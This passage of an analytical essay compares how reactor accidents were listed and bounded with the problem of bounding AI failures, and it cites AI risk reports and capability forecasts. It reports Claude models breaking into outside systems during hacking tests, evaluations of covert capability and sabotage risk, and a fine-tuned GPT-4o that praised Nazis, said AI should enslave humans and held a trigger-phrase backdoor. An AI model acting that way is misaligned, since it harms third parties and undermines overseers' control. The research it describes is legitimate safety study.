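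Von Hippel had a point that much of the confidence came from analysis. The largest commercial reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, that record alone could show only that meltdowns happened less than about once in 100 reactor-years. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and the case for that lower rate depended on the trees and on data about individual parts. The reviewers also thought that the study had understated its uncertainty. The team had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the team believed.

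In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. NRC historian Thomas Wellock jokes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that risk assessment was then dead for two months.

### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators. The backup supply also failed because of a maintenance error. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open, although the control panel indicated that it had closed. The open valve acted as a small leak, and water drained out through it. The operators misunderstood their instruments and turned off pumps that they needed. About half of the fuel melted. The containment held most of the radioactive material, and people outside received only small doses.

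Regulators had expected the analysis of a large pipe break to cover an accident like this. But a small leak keeps the pressure too high for some of the emergency pumps, so the plant has to rely on others that deliver less water. A small leak also develops slowly enough for operators to intervene. In the notation of the first section, regulators assumed that q(x) ≤ q(b), where x is the small leak and b the large break. This may well have been true of a leak with the emergency pumps running, but a leak in which operators switched them off was a different accident that the large break did not bound.

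The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980 that the review of design basis accidents was "not good enough to pinpoint many important design weaknesses". The review did not cover some important accidents, and it included little about the role of control room operators.

The NRC stopped issuing licences for a time and drew up an action plan, which it published in May 1980. Its advisory committee complained that a draft covered so much that it diluted the important items. A new rule that year required satisfactory emergency plans. Another rule dealt with the hydrogen from overheated cladding. Owners of some boiling-water reactors had to fill the containment with inert gas so that hydrogen could not burn, and some other plants needed igniters to burn it off in small amounts.

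The NRC also considered a much larger change, which was to require designers to deal with melted cores in general. It announced in October 1980 that it might do this, left the question open for nearly five years, and dropped the idea in its *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985). The agency's staff judged that, among reactor accidents, those beyond the design basis were the main danger to the public, but the commission concluded that existing plants were safe enough without immediate new rules. It planned to have each plant examined separately instead. Every risk assessment of a particular plant had so far found weaknesses more or less unique to that plant, which owners could usually fix cheaply.

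Three Mile Island was less of a surprise than it first appears, because the regulator, the NRC, already had a list that included the accident's main ingredients. Rasmussen's team had concluded four years earlier that small leaks, ordinary upsets and human error contributed a lot to the risk, and that large pipe breaks mattered less than people thought. In September 1978, six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not adequately reflected this in its research or regulation.

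The warning was not very specific. Bartel points out that the team had studied a different make of reactor and had not identified a sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off the pumps. Someone reading the study in 1978 would have known to worry about small leaks and operators' mistakes, and could have paid for better training and clearer control panels, but would not have known which valve or meter to look at.

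### Failure to shut down and loss of all power

The NRC was slower still to deal with two other accidents that analysts had described. One was a failure of the control rods to go in when the reactor needed to shut down. In drawing up its accident list, the NRC assumed that they always would. The AEC's advisers began to question this assumption in the late 1960s. One partial remedy for boiling-water reactors was to stop certain water pumps automatically, which weakens the chain reaction. In the plant that Rasmussen's team studied, this cut the calculated chance of a meltdown after such a failure by a factor of ten. Many reactors lacked the feature in 1975, and Lewis and colleagues noted that some still lacked it in 1978. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. The NRC issued a rule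 on such failures in 1984, about fifteen years after the first warnings.

Canadian engineers had tackled the problem earlier because their country had a different accident. In 1952, the core of NRX, a research reactor in Ontario, was badly damaged, partly because its complicated shutdown system was sensitive to dirt. Canadian regulators later required designers to analyse every accident as if one shutdown system had failed completely, however unlikely that was. The designers of CANDU, Canada's main type of power reactor, eventually added a second, independent system. *Design Basis Accidents* gives the assumed shutdown failure as an example of an accident on the list "just because of history". Physics explains some of the difference between the two countries, because American reactors tend to lose power as they heat up and so have some protection if the rods fail. But each country's list also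 seems to have depended on which accident it happened to have first.

The loss of all alternating-current power has a similar history. Many of a plant's pumps need this power, and designers assumed that either the grid or emergency diesel generators would supply it. In 1975, Rasmussen's team identified the loss of both as an important route to a meltdown. Bartel notes that the NRC did not require plants to prepare for it until 1988.

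Regulators generally acted faster after an accident than after a written warning. They issued a rule on emergency planning within two years of Three Mile Island and one on fires five years after Browns Ferry. These are only a few cases, and some problems were harder to fix than others, but these cases suggest that analysts often knew about a gap long before anyone closed it, and that the history of the rules makes reactor accidents look more surprising than they were.

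### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant from the grid. The emergency generators started, and the reactors that had been running shut down and kept cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site and knocked out most of the remaining power, and three cores melted. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. Under Japanese safety guidance, designers did not have to plan for a long loss of power, because workers could be expected to restore it.

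The tsunami's effect at Fukushima, a total loss of power, had been on American accident lists since 1975, and Bartel notes that the NRC had analysed similar events in a 1990 study of five plants. The unexpected part was the height of the wave at this site, and even that is debatable, because TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres.

In December 1979, the NRC's advisory committee had already recommended studying whether a large release of radioactivity from one reactor would prevent staff from keeping its neighbours safe. At Fukushima, radiation and explosions at one reactor repeatedly interrupted work on the others. Filling the containments with inert gas, as the earlier hydrogen rule required for similar American plants, did not prevent the explosions, because the hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings and ignited there.

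The NRC acted quickly this time. By March 2012 it had ordered American plants to install better instruments in used-fuel pools, fit stronger vents to certain boiling-water reactors, and keep equipment that staff could use in an accident of any cause. It also had owners reassess the floods and earthquakes their plants might face.

### The maturity argument

*Design Basis Accidents* states that no method of identifying accidents in advance can guarantee a complete list, so the best approach is to combine several. For many years, Canada's regulator gave designers long lists of accidents and required them to search for any it had missed. Designers also leave some accidents off on purpose. Few reactors could survive the sudden bursting of the main pressure vessel, so engineers try to show that it is too unlikely to need a defence. Some calculations put the frequency below once in 100 million years,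 but the course text advises students to treat that figure with some scepticism.

The text adds that technologies have their accidents early, "if we are fortunate", while they are small and people can still apply the lessons. Its examples of unpleasant surprises are the *Hindenburg* airship, the 1974 chemical explosion at Flixborough in England and the *Titanic*. These fit the pattern badly, because none was small and the *Hindenburg* burned 37 years after the first Zeppelin flew. The reactor record is mixed. NRX was an early research reactor, but Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were full-size power stations.

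With this history behind it, the argument that AI is merely younger than nuclear power has five premises:

1. No method can guarantee a complete list of a technology's accidents in advance, so every new technology starts with gaps.
2. Regulators licensed reactors despite such gaps, and then repaired many of them after accidents, near misses and new analysis.
3. The gaps that remain in the reactor list are small enough to meet the standard of Lewis and colleagues.
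4. AI is at an early point in a similar process, which is why it has no such list yet.
5. With enough experience, AI's list would converge in the same way. This is the weakest premise.

If all five are true, the difference is one of degree.

The history supports the first two premises well. Humboldt Bay, a small plant in California that opened in 1962, is a good example of repair. By 1976 regulators had required 22 upgrades for problems it shared with other plants and raised another 42 safety issues specific to its design. The NRC dealt with hydrogen, failure to shut down and total loss of power through separate rules, however, so those repairs did not lengthen the list of design basis accidents.

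There is reasonable evidence that the reactor list has converged. A German study of the Biblis plant used methods similar to Rasmussen's and got similar results. So did the NRC's 1990 study, which had 15 more years of data and found that plants were somewhat safer than the 1975 study had estimated. Robert Budnitz, who had been one of Lewis's reviewers, said in a 2015 lecture that the 1975 study had missed no important accident sequence. This is an expert's opinion rather than a test, and it is easier to defend if "sequence" means something as broad as a small leak made worse by operators. The 1975 study also concentrated on faults that begin inside a plant running at full power. Later analysts had to do much more work on fires, earthquakes and floods, and flooding caused the Fukushima accident.

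AI is plausibly at an early stage, and the 1950s are the best evidence for this. General Electric could not imagine all the ways in which its reactors might fail. Some experts the AEC consulted for a 1957 report refused to estimate the probability of an accident because they thought nobody could know it. Eighteen years later, Rasmussen's team published an estimate that has held up fairly well. People who say today that nobody could list the failures of a general-purpose AI might be making the same mistake. But a technology whose failures nobody could ever list would also have no list in its early years, so AI's youth doesn't show which view is right.

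The remaining premise, that AI's list would converge in the same way, rests only on an analogy with reactors, and the analogy depends on conditions that AI may not share. Reactor designs changed quickly in the 1960s, when the assumption about containment broke down, and much more slowly afterwards. The NRC's 1985 statement mentions that no American utility had ordered a new reactor since December 1978, and that the agency expected the next ones to be improved versions of the same water-cooled type. Engineers had decades to learn about a fixed set of machines, and a lesson from one plant usually applied to dozens of others. AI developers release new models every few months. AI's list might still converge, but the reactor record does not show that a list can do so while the technology changes that quickly.

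The surprises in reactors were also closely related. A fire in Alabama, a stuck valve in Pennsylvania and a tsunami in Japan had almost nothing in common as causes, but each threatened to leave hot fuel without cooling water, so work on one helped with the next. Rasmussen's team relied on this when it explained why it had probably not missed anything important. Its three further reasons, none of which depended on how many accidents engineers had already seen, concerned where the radioactive material was, what had to happen before much of it could escape, and what could melt the fuel.

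## Whether anything bounds AI failures as physics bounds reactor accidents

Rasmussen's reasons suggest that AI may differ from nuclear power in more than age. The list of reactor accidents could be useful while incomplete because physics limited what the missing accidents could do. Before 1975, few engineers had imagined a candle setting fire to a plant's cables, but engineers knew roughly how much radioactive material a core contained and how much heat it would give off after shutting down. If nothing comparable limits AI failures, an incomplete list of them is much less useful, and adding more failures to it would not by itself provide a limit.

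### What the core contains

A reactor gets about one megawatt-day of heat from each gram of uranium it splits. A large one producing 3,000 megawatts of heat therefore splits about 3 kilograms a day, or a little over a tonne in a year at full power. The split uranium becomes fission products, the smaller atoms that make used fuel so radioactive. Operators can calculate the stock of fission products from the plant's power records, and no accident can release more than that, whatever starts it.

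This limit is no use for licensing by itself, since releasing all the radioactive material would be a catastrophe. Engineers get tighter limits by asking what has to happen before much of it can escape. A reactor's three safety functions are to control the chain reaction, remove heat and confine radioactive material. Rasmussen's team pointed out that a large release starts with overheated fuel, so either the chain reaction has produced too much heat or the cooling has removed too little. The material must then get past the remaining barriers, such as the containment.

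Three functions may sound like the sort of broad categories that make a list complete but worthless. They are more useful than that because engineers can put numbers on them, and the numbers for heat removal are especially good. A rule of thumb for decay heat goes back to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner in the 1940s. If a reactor has run at power P₀ for T seconds, then t seconds after it shuts down it still produces about

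P(t) = 0.066 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)].

Suppose the 3,000-megawatt reactor has run for a year, or about 31.6 million seconds. An hour after shutdown, t is 3,600, and

P = 0.066 × 3,000 × (0.194 − 0.032) ≈ 32 megawatts.

The last column of the table gives the amount of cold water that this heat would boil away at ordinary pressure.

| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled away |
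|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4 per cent | 192 megawatts | 74 litres a second |
| 1 hour | 1.1 per cent | 32 megawatts | 12 litres a second |
| 1 day | 0.5 per cent | 14 megawatts | 5 litres a second |

The American Nuclear Society's standard curve, which is based on measurements, gives somewhat higher figures of roughly 40 to 45 megawatts after an hour and 15 to 18 after a day, partly because the rule of thumb leaves out the heat from heavy elements such as neptunium. By either estimate, a single fire hose could supply enough cooling water after a day if all of it reached the fuel.

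The decay heat formula doesn't include the cause of the accident. A stuck valve, a cable fire and a tsunami all leave the same reactor with the same decay heat to remove, and so would an accident nobody has imagined, as long as the chain reaction stops. In the notation of the first section, engineers can limit an important part of q(x) even when x isn't on their list. They can use the curve to choose a portable pump for "an accident of any cause", the kind of pump the NRC wanted plants to have after Fukushima.

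But the formula gives only the amount of cooling the core needs. The cause of the accident still determines whether the plant can deliver it. At Fukushima the decay heat was predictable, but the pumps had no power, and high pressure in the reactors later kept out water from fire engines. The reaction between cladding and steam can also add heat. The amount of zirconium in the core limits this heat, but the limit is still dangerously high.

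### A few measurements

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that operators can monitor a reactor core with a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. They don't need to know what is happening in each fuel rod, just as a nurse can monitor a patient by temperature, breathing and pulse. Engineers work out safe limits for these quantities, and a fairly simple protection system can then shut the reactor down if one of them goes outside its limits.

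In the same paper, Bloomfield and Rushby describe design basis events as a way to deal with an infinite set of possibilities outside the plant. An engineer picks the heaviest object that could credibly hit the reactor building, or the largest credible tsunami, and designs for that. They admit that it is hard to judge what is credible, and TEPCO's estimate of a 6-metre wave was wrong. But the engineers at least knew to estimate the height of a wave. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby warn, it "may be difficult to enumerate a set with adequate coverage".

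Bloomfield and Rushby, who describe themselves as outsiders to AI, say this cautiously and don't try to prove that the task is impossible. They attribute the difficulty to the poor understanding of trained models and the variety of things people build with them. The variety matters less once someone has chosen an application, so they suggest working through a range of representative applications in detail.

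Bloomfield and Rushby's evidence from aviation suggests that choosing what to measure is harder than keeping it within limits. They report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that a system met its specification. The trouble has come from safety requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Physics helps nuclear engineers a lot in deciding what their requirements should cover, but AI developers have no equivalent.

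### Chernobyl

The decay heat curve applies only after the chain reaction has stopped. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were running a low-power test on an RBMK reactor. Losing the water stops the chain reaction in a pressurised water reactor, but the RBMK used graphite to slow neutrons, and the main effect of its water was to absorb some of them. When the water boiled, more neutrons survived, so the power rose and boiled more water.

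The operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods started to move in, but for the first few seconds the graphite section below each rod's absorbing part strengthened the reaction near the bottom of the core. The power rose sharply, and the last recorded reading was above 30,000 megawatts, about ten times full power and roughly 150 times the decay heat of a reactor that size one second after shutdown. Explosions destroyed the reactor, which had no containment building like the one that held at Three Mile Island.

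*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists Chernobyl among "system failures", in which parts that work as intended interact in ways their designers did not anticipate, sometimes after another part has broken. The control rods at Chernobyl did move as designed. But the danger was already partly known, because tests in 1983 at another RBMK reactor, at Ignalina in Lithuania, had revealed the effect of the rods' graphite sections.

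The Chernobyl reactor could not release more radioactive material than it held. It released all of its xenon, about half of its iodine, perhaps a third of its caesium and a few per cent of the fuel itself. The limit on heat failed, though engineers elsewhere had secured that limit by choosing a different design. The American General Design Criteria require a core whose immediate nuclear response tends to counteract a sudden increase in the reaction. The Soviet Union later changed the fuel and control rods in its remaining RBMKs to make them more stable.

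Physics alone did not make reactor accidents boundable. The same laws applied at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, but the designers' choices determined whether those laws would help contain an accident. This weakens the contrast with AI a little, since AI developers also make design choices, but they would still need some quantity that those choices could keep within a known limit.

### Limits on access and outputs

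The dangerous material in a nuclear plant is on the site. A language model's parameters are harmless on a disk, and the harm the model can do depends on the bank accounts, computer networks and people it can reach. Physics limits the computers that run the model, since they need chips and electricity, and someone can switch them off. But we can infer little from these limits about how much harm the model could do, because sending a patient the wrong dose takes no more energy than sending the right one.

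Developers can instead set limits where the model meets the outside world. Suppose a company uses 50 AI agents to pay its bills, and its bank refuses to let any of them spend more than £200 a day (the numbers are invented). The agents can then spend at most

50 × £200 = £10,000 a day,

whether they fail because of a software error, a trick by a fraudster or something strange in their training. Like the decay heat formula, this limit doesn't depend on the cause. But it covers only payments, and an agent that can also send email might leak customers' records. The company has to find every channel through which its agents can do harm and limit each one. That is a completeness problem again, although a much smaller one than listing every prompt.

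The company also has to be right about what its agents can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The testers told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three cases. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

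Better inspection would help, as with the badly separated cables at Browns Ferry, so the incidents are reasonable evidence for a difference of degree. They also show that a limit on access, unlike the limit on how much iodine a core contains, is an engineered barrier and can have holes.

Restricting what a model may output can give a stronger guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting a separate, well-tested "guard" around an AI component, especially where a result is hard to produce but easy to check. Mathematical proof is close to ideal for this, because a small program can check every step of a proof that a model produces. If the program is sound, it accepts no false proof, however oddly the model behaves. Engineers can similarly restrict an AI component in a plant to a few permitted commands.

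No such guard program exists for medical advice or for an email to a colleague. Even for a self-driving car, where the harm is physical and easy to describe, the guard has to know where the other vehicles are, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that it is difficult to build one that can do this without machine learning. A guard that uses machine learning may still prevent many accidents, but it has the same weakness as the system it is supposed to limit. Restricting a model enough to give firm guarantees also removes most of what makes it general-purpose.

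### Limited capability

Developers can release a general-purpose model with few such restrictions and still argue that it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this argument to assess the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. Another is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, which is a claim about completeness.

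Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not remove anything.

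This argument is the closest thing general-purpose AI has to a physical bound. If a harmful act requires an ability that a model lacks, no prompt, hidden aim or training fault will lead the model to do it, so nobody has to list them all. A reactor engineer uses much the same reasoning to conclude that fuel cannot melt without enough heat.

Decay heat falls without anyone doing anything, while AI companies work hard to make their models more capable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk from harmful autonomous actions by the company's summer 2025 models as very low, though not negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic rated this risk as "low" for its newer models.

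The limit may also be wearing out faster than it used to. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the models' benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose a model was two years away from some dangerous level of ability at the old rate. At the new rate, the margin would last

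24 months ÷ 1.9 ≈ 13 months,

or between about 9 and 16 months across the interval. This assumes that the dangerous ability improves in step with benchmark scores, which it may not.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how large the margin is. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, because someone may later get better results from it with better tools or instructions. Anthropic lists as weaknesses in its own argument that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

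Even people with access to the same data can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

The thresholds for biological weapons are no clearer, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one exercise, graders estimated that the work experts did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the new model had not reached the next threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what number would have. By contrast, a reactor owner can say how far the calculated cladding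 temperature is below its limit.

Reactors similarly became too large in the 1960s for regulators to keep assuming that the containment would survive a meltdown. Regulators could rely instead on emergency cooling, which engineers could at least calculate and test in parts. If AI models become too capable for developers to argue that limited capability makes them safe, developers will have to rely on safeguards and on knowledge of their models' goals. Jurkovic and colleagues gave less weight to those parts of Anthropic's case.

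Companies could also keep the bound by agreeing not to build models above a certain level of capability, similar to the cap on fuel use in American reactors. They would need a measure of capability that tracks danger well enough to serve as a limit, and a good deal of restraint.

### Between the tested points

Even good limits are of little use if a system can behave very differently between the cases engineers have examined. The computer scientist David Parnas thought this was the basic trouble with software. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned missile shield known as "Star Wars", and sent eight short essays explaining why nobody would be able to trust the shield's software.

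Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that older kinds of engineering mostly deal with continuous systems, in which small changes in input cause correspondingly small changes in output. Such a system "can contain no hidden surprises" as long as its parts stay within their normal range. The blog Wordyard (2007) gives the example of a radio's volume knob. If you know the volume at two settings, you can safely estimate it at a setting between them.

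A digital system jumps between separate states. Engineers can test every state if there are only a few. A computer chip has far too many, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely. Software has an enormous number of states and little of this repetition. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove, so he was claiming a difference in kind between software and most other engineering.

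Parnas overstated how predictable physical systems are. A continuous quantity can still change very steeply, and engineers can interpolate safely only if they know the largest possible slope (K in the earlier section on open-ended inputs). Reactor engineers worry about "cliff edges", where a slightly worse event has a much worse result. A tsunami that stops just below the top of a sea wall does almost no damage, while one slightly higher can flood the generators.

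Parnas was also too pessimistic about software. He wrote that mathematical logic was far from handling even small programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. It has about 8,700 lines of code, which is small by commercial standards but too large to test exhaustively. The proof was possible because people had written both the code and a precise specification, and nobody has a specification like that for a general-purpose model.

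Learned systems don't fit neatly into Parnas's categories. A neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, and the functions between its layers are usually continuous. In this respect it is more like an analog device, such as a radio, than a conventional program, such as payroll software. Developers rely on this continuity when they train a network by repeatedly making small changes to its parameters that slightly reduce its errors.

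Unfortunately, the slope can be enormous. If a network has 100 layers and each can at most double the size of a change, then all that follows for the whole network is

K ≤ 2^100 ≈ 10^30,

which is true but useless. Real networks are usually much less sensitive than this, but not reliably so. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make networks misidentify pictures by changing them too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have since built image classifiers with proven limits on how much such small changes can matter, generally at some cost in accuracy. A steep slope is therefore partly a result of design, as the RBMK's instability was.

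A language model's behavior can jump as well as change steeply. Its input and output change by whole tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, and the choice affects everything that comes after it. A tiny shift in the probabilities can therefore make the model start answering a request instead of refusing it. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026), Anthropic has found that even the arrangement of the answer options can change the result of a safety test.

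On average, small changes disrupt language models much less than they disrupt ordinary software. A spelling mistake in a question rarely affects the answer, while a missing bracket can stop a program from running. But a bounding case has to cover the worst behaviour in its group, so good average behaviour is not enough to establish one.

Making a language model respond smoothly to every change of wording would not help, because adding "not" to an instruction is a very small edit that should completely change what a good model does. Developers would need to measure the distance between prompts by their meaning and the harm that could follow, and nobody has such a measure that is precise enough to calculate K.

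## Whether new AI capabilities and failures can be foreseen

Developers may be able to forecast a model's behaviour even if they cannot calculate a limit on it. Insurers have no equation for car crashes, but they predict next year's number well enough to set prices, because it usually resembles last year's. If AI's abilities and failures followed similar patterns, developers could prepare for many of them without understanding much of what happens inside a model.

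Past surprises do not settle whether new AI capabilities and failures can be foreseen, because people can be surprised by events that were foreseeable. The tsunami at Fukushima surprised the plant's owner three years after its own engineers had calculated that such a wave was possible. To show that AI differs in kind, people would have to show that its capabilities and failures are unpredictable in principle, so that a forecaster with more data and practice would still miss them. If people have merely failed to predict them so far, the difference may be one of degree.

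Forecasters have tried to predict how capable models will be overall, how well they will do a particular task, and whether they will fail in a particular way. They have generally done worse on the narrower targets.

### Overall capability

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index of general AI capability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, and the scores of the 13 models that set records between then and June 2026 lie close to a straight line over time.

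Epoch extended this line using data it collected on 1 September 2026 and projected a score of about 168 for 12 November, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter two days later. That score was just inside the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. The miss of about six points was still fairly small for an index that had climbed 37 points in a little over two years.

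But the line is only that straight because it starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Before then, scores had risen by about 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended that slope from September 2024 would have expected a score of about 146 in November 2026, but OpenAI's o3 beat that in April 2025. So the index is easy to predict while the slope stays the same, but nothing in the earlier scores indicated that the slope was about to more than double.

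Human forecasters also expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster who allowed six to 18 months for what these leaders promised in six would have been fairly accurate.

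Forecasters can correct for an error that nearly always goes in the same direction, which supports the difference-of-degree view. But these 18 months are one episode, in which a single acceleration surprised many people at once. A forecaster who now raises every estimate a little will overestimate progress when it slows.

Even a perfect forecast of the index would be of limited use for listing possible accidents, because nobody can work out from a score of 174 what a model might do wrong. By contrast, an engineer can calculate a reactor's decay heat from how much power it has been producing.

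### Particular skills and the dispute over emergence

GPT-3's jump from 8 to 80 per cent on three-digit addition was one of many such jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Their examples included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, and Wei later counted 137 such abilities. If they were right, a developer could test a series of models for a dangerous skill, find nothing, and then train a slightly larger model that had it.

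Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives no marks unless the whole answer is right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a mark is

p × p × … × p = p^L.

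For an answer ten tokens long, this gives:

| Accuracy on each token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

The model improves steadily in the first column, but its all-or-nothing score in the second barely changes and then jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the improvement was smooth. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one of which was all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

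Wei and colleagues had mentioned this possibility themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that models never gain abilities abruptly, but their result seriously weakens the argument that the jumps show unpredictability in principle, because a forecaster who had measured accuracy per token could have predicted most of them.

The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for safety, though, because a hacker who completes nine of ten steps has not broken in. Developers therefore have to predict that score, and they can do so only if they know what the steps are and can give partial credit for completing some of them.

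Some jumps in ability may also remain when the scoring method changes. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models performed at chance on certain tasks until their loss, the measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a particular level. This happened even when the scores gave partial credit. But developers can predict loss quite well, so once such a threshold had been found, they could predict when a model would reach it. An abrupt change can therefore be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature.

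Later work on particular tasks is less encouraging than the theory. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published results and found that, as models grew, performance on a task closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Forecasts of AI test scores for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate on some tests. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7 per cent. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6 per cent. The largest error was on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters were therefore most wrong about the most dangerous of these skills,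 which is a little worrying, although one result is weak evidence.

Forecasting further ahead was harder. In March 2025, Todd expected models to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 if trends continued, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

AI can also improve sharply at one skill while its average across skills barely changes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported a score of 65.5 per cent on the company's programming test, up from 45.3 for the previous best. It was the largest jump between successive leading models that Mercor had recorded, and the margin of error, about 6 points on each score, was too small to explain it. The record on Epoch's index rose by less than one point.

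All these forecasts were about skills that somebody had already written a test for. Models can also develop skills that their developers did not aim for. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, including on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Anthropic was looking for this and describes it as part of a trend, but forecasters have no trend to extend when nobody tests for a skill, as was once the case with predicting reoffending.

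### A failure that experts did not expect

Failures are even harder to forecast than capabilities. Developers add computing power to improve capabilities and have years of results to go by, while failures are often side effects.

The best-known example comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security hole that the answer doesn't mention. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. The researchers then asked the model ordinary open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, they classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi leaders and dangerous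 suggestions for bored users. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code produced almost no misaligned answers, so the bad code alone did not explain the misalignment. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. That model seemed normal unless the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have missed the problem.

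Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident while studying something else. Before publishing, they gave other AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence than the usual claim that nobody foresaw a result, because the researchers gave them without knowing which results were real.

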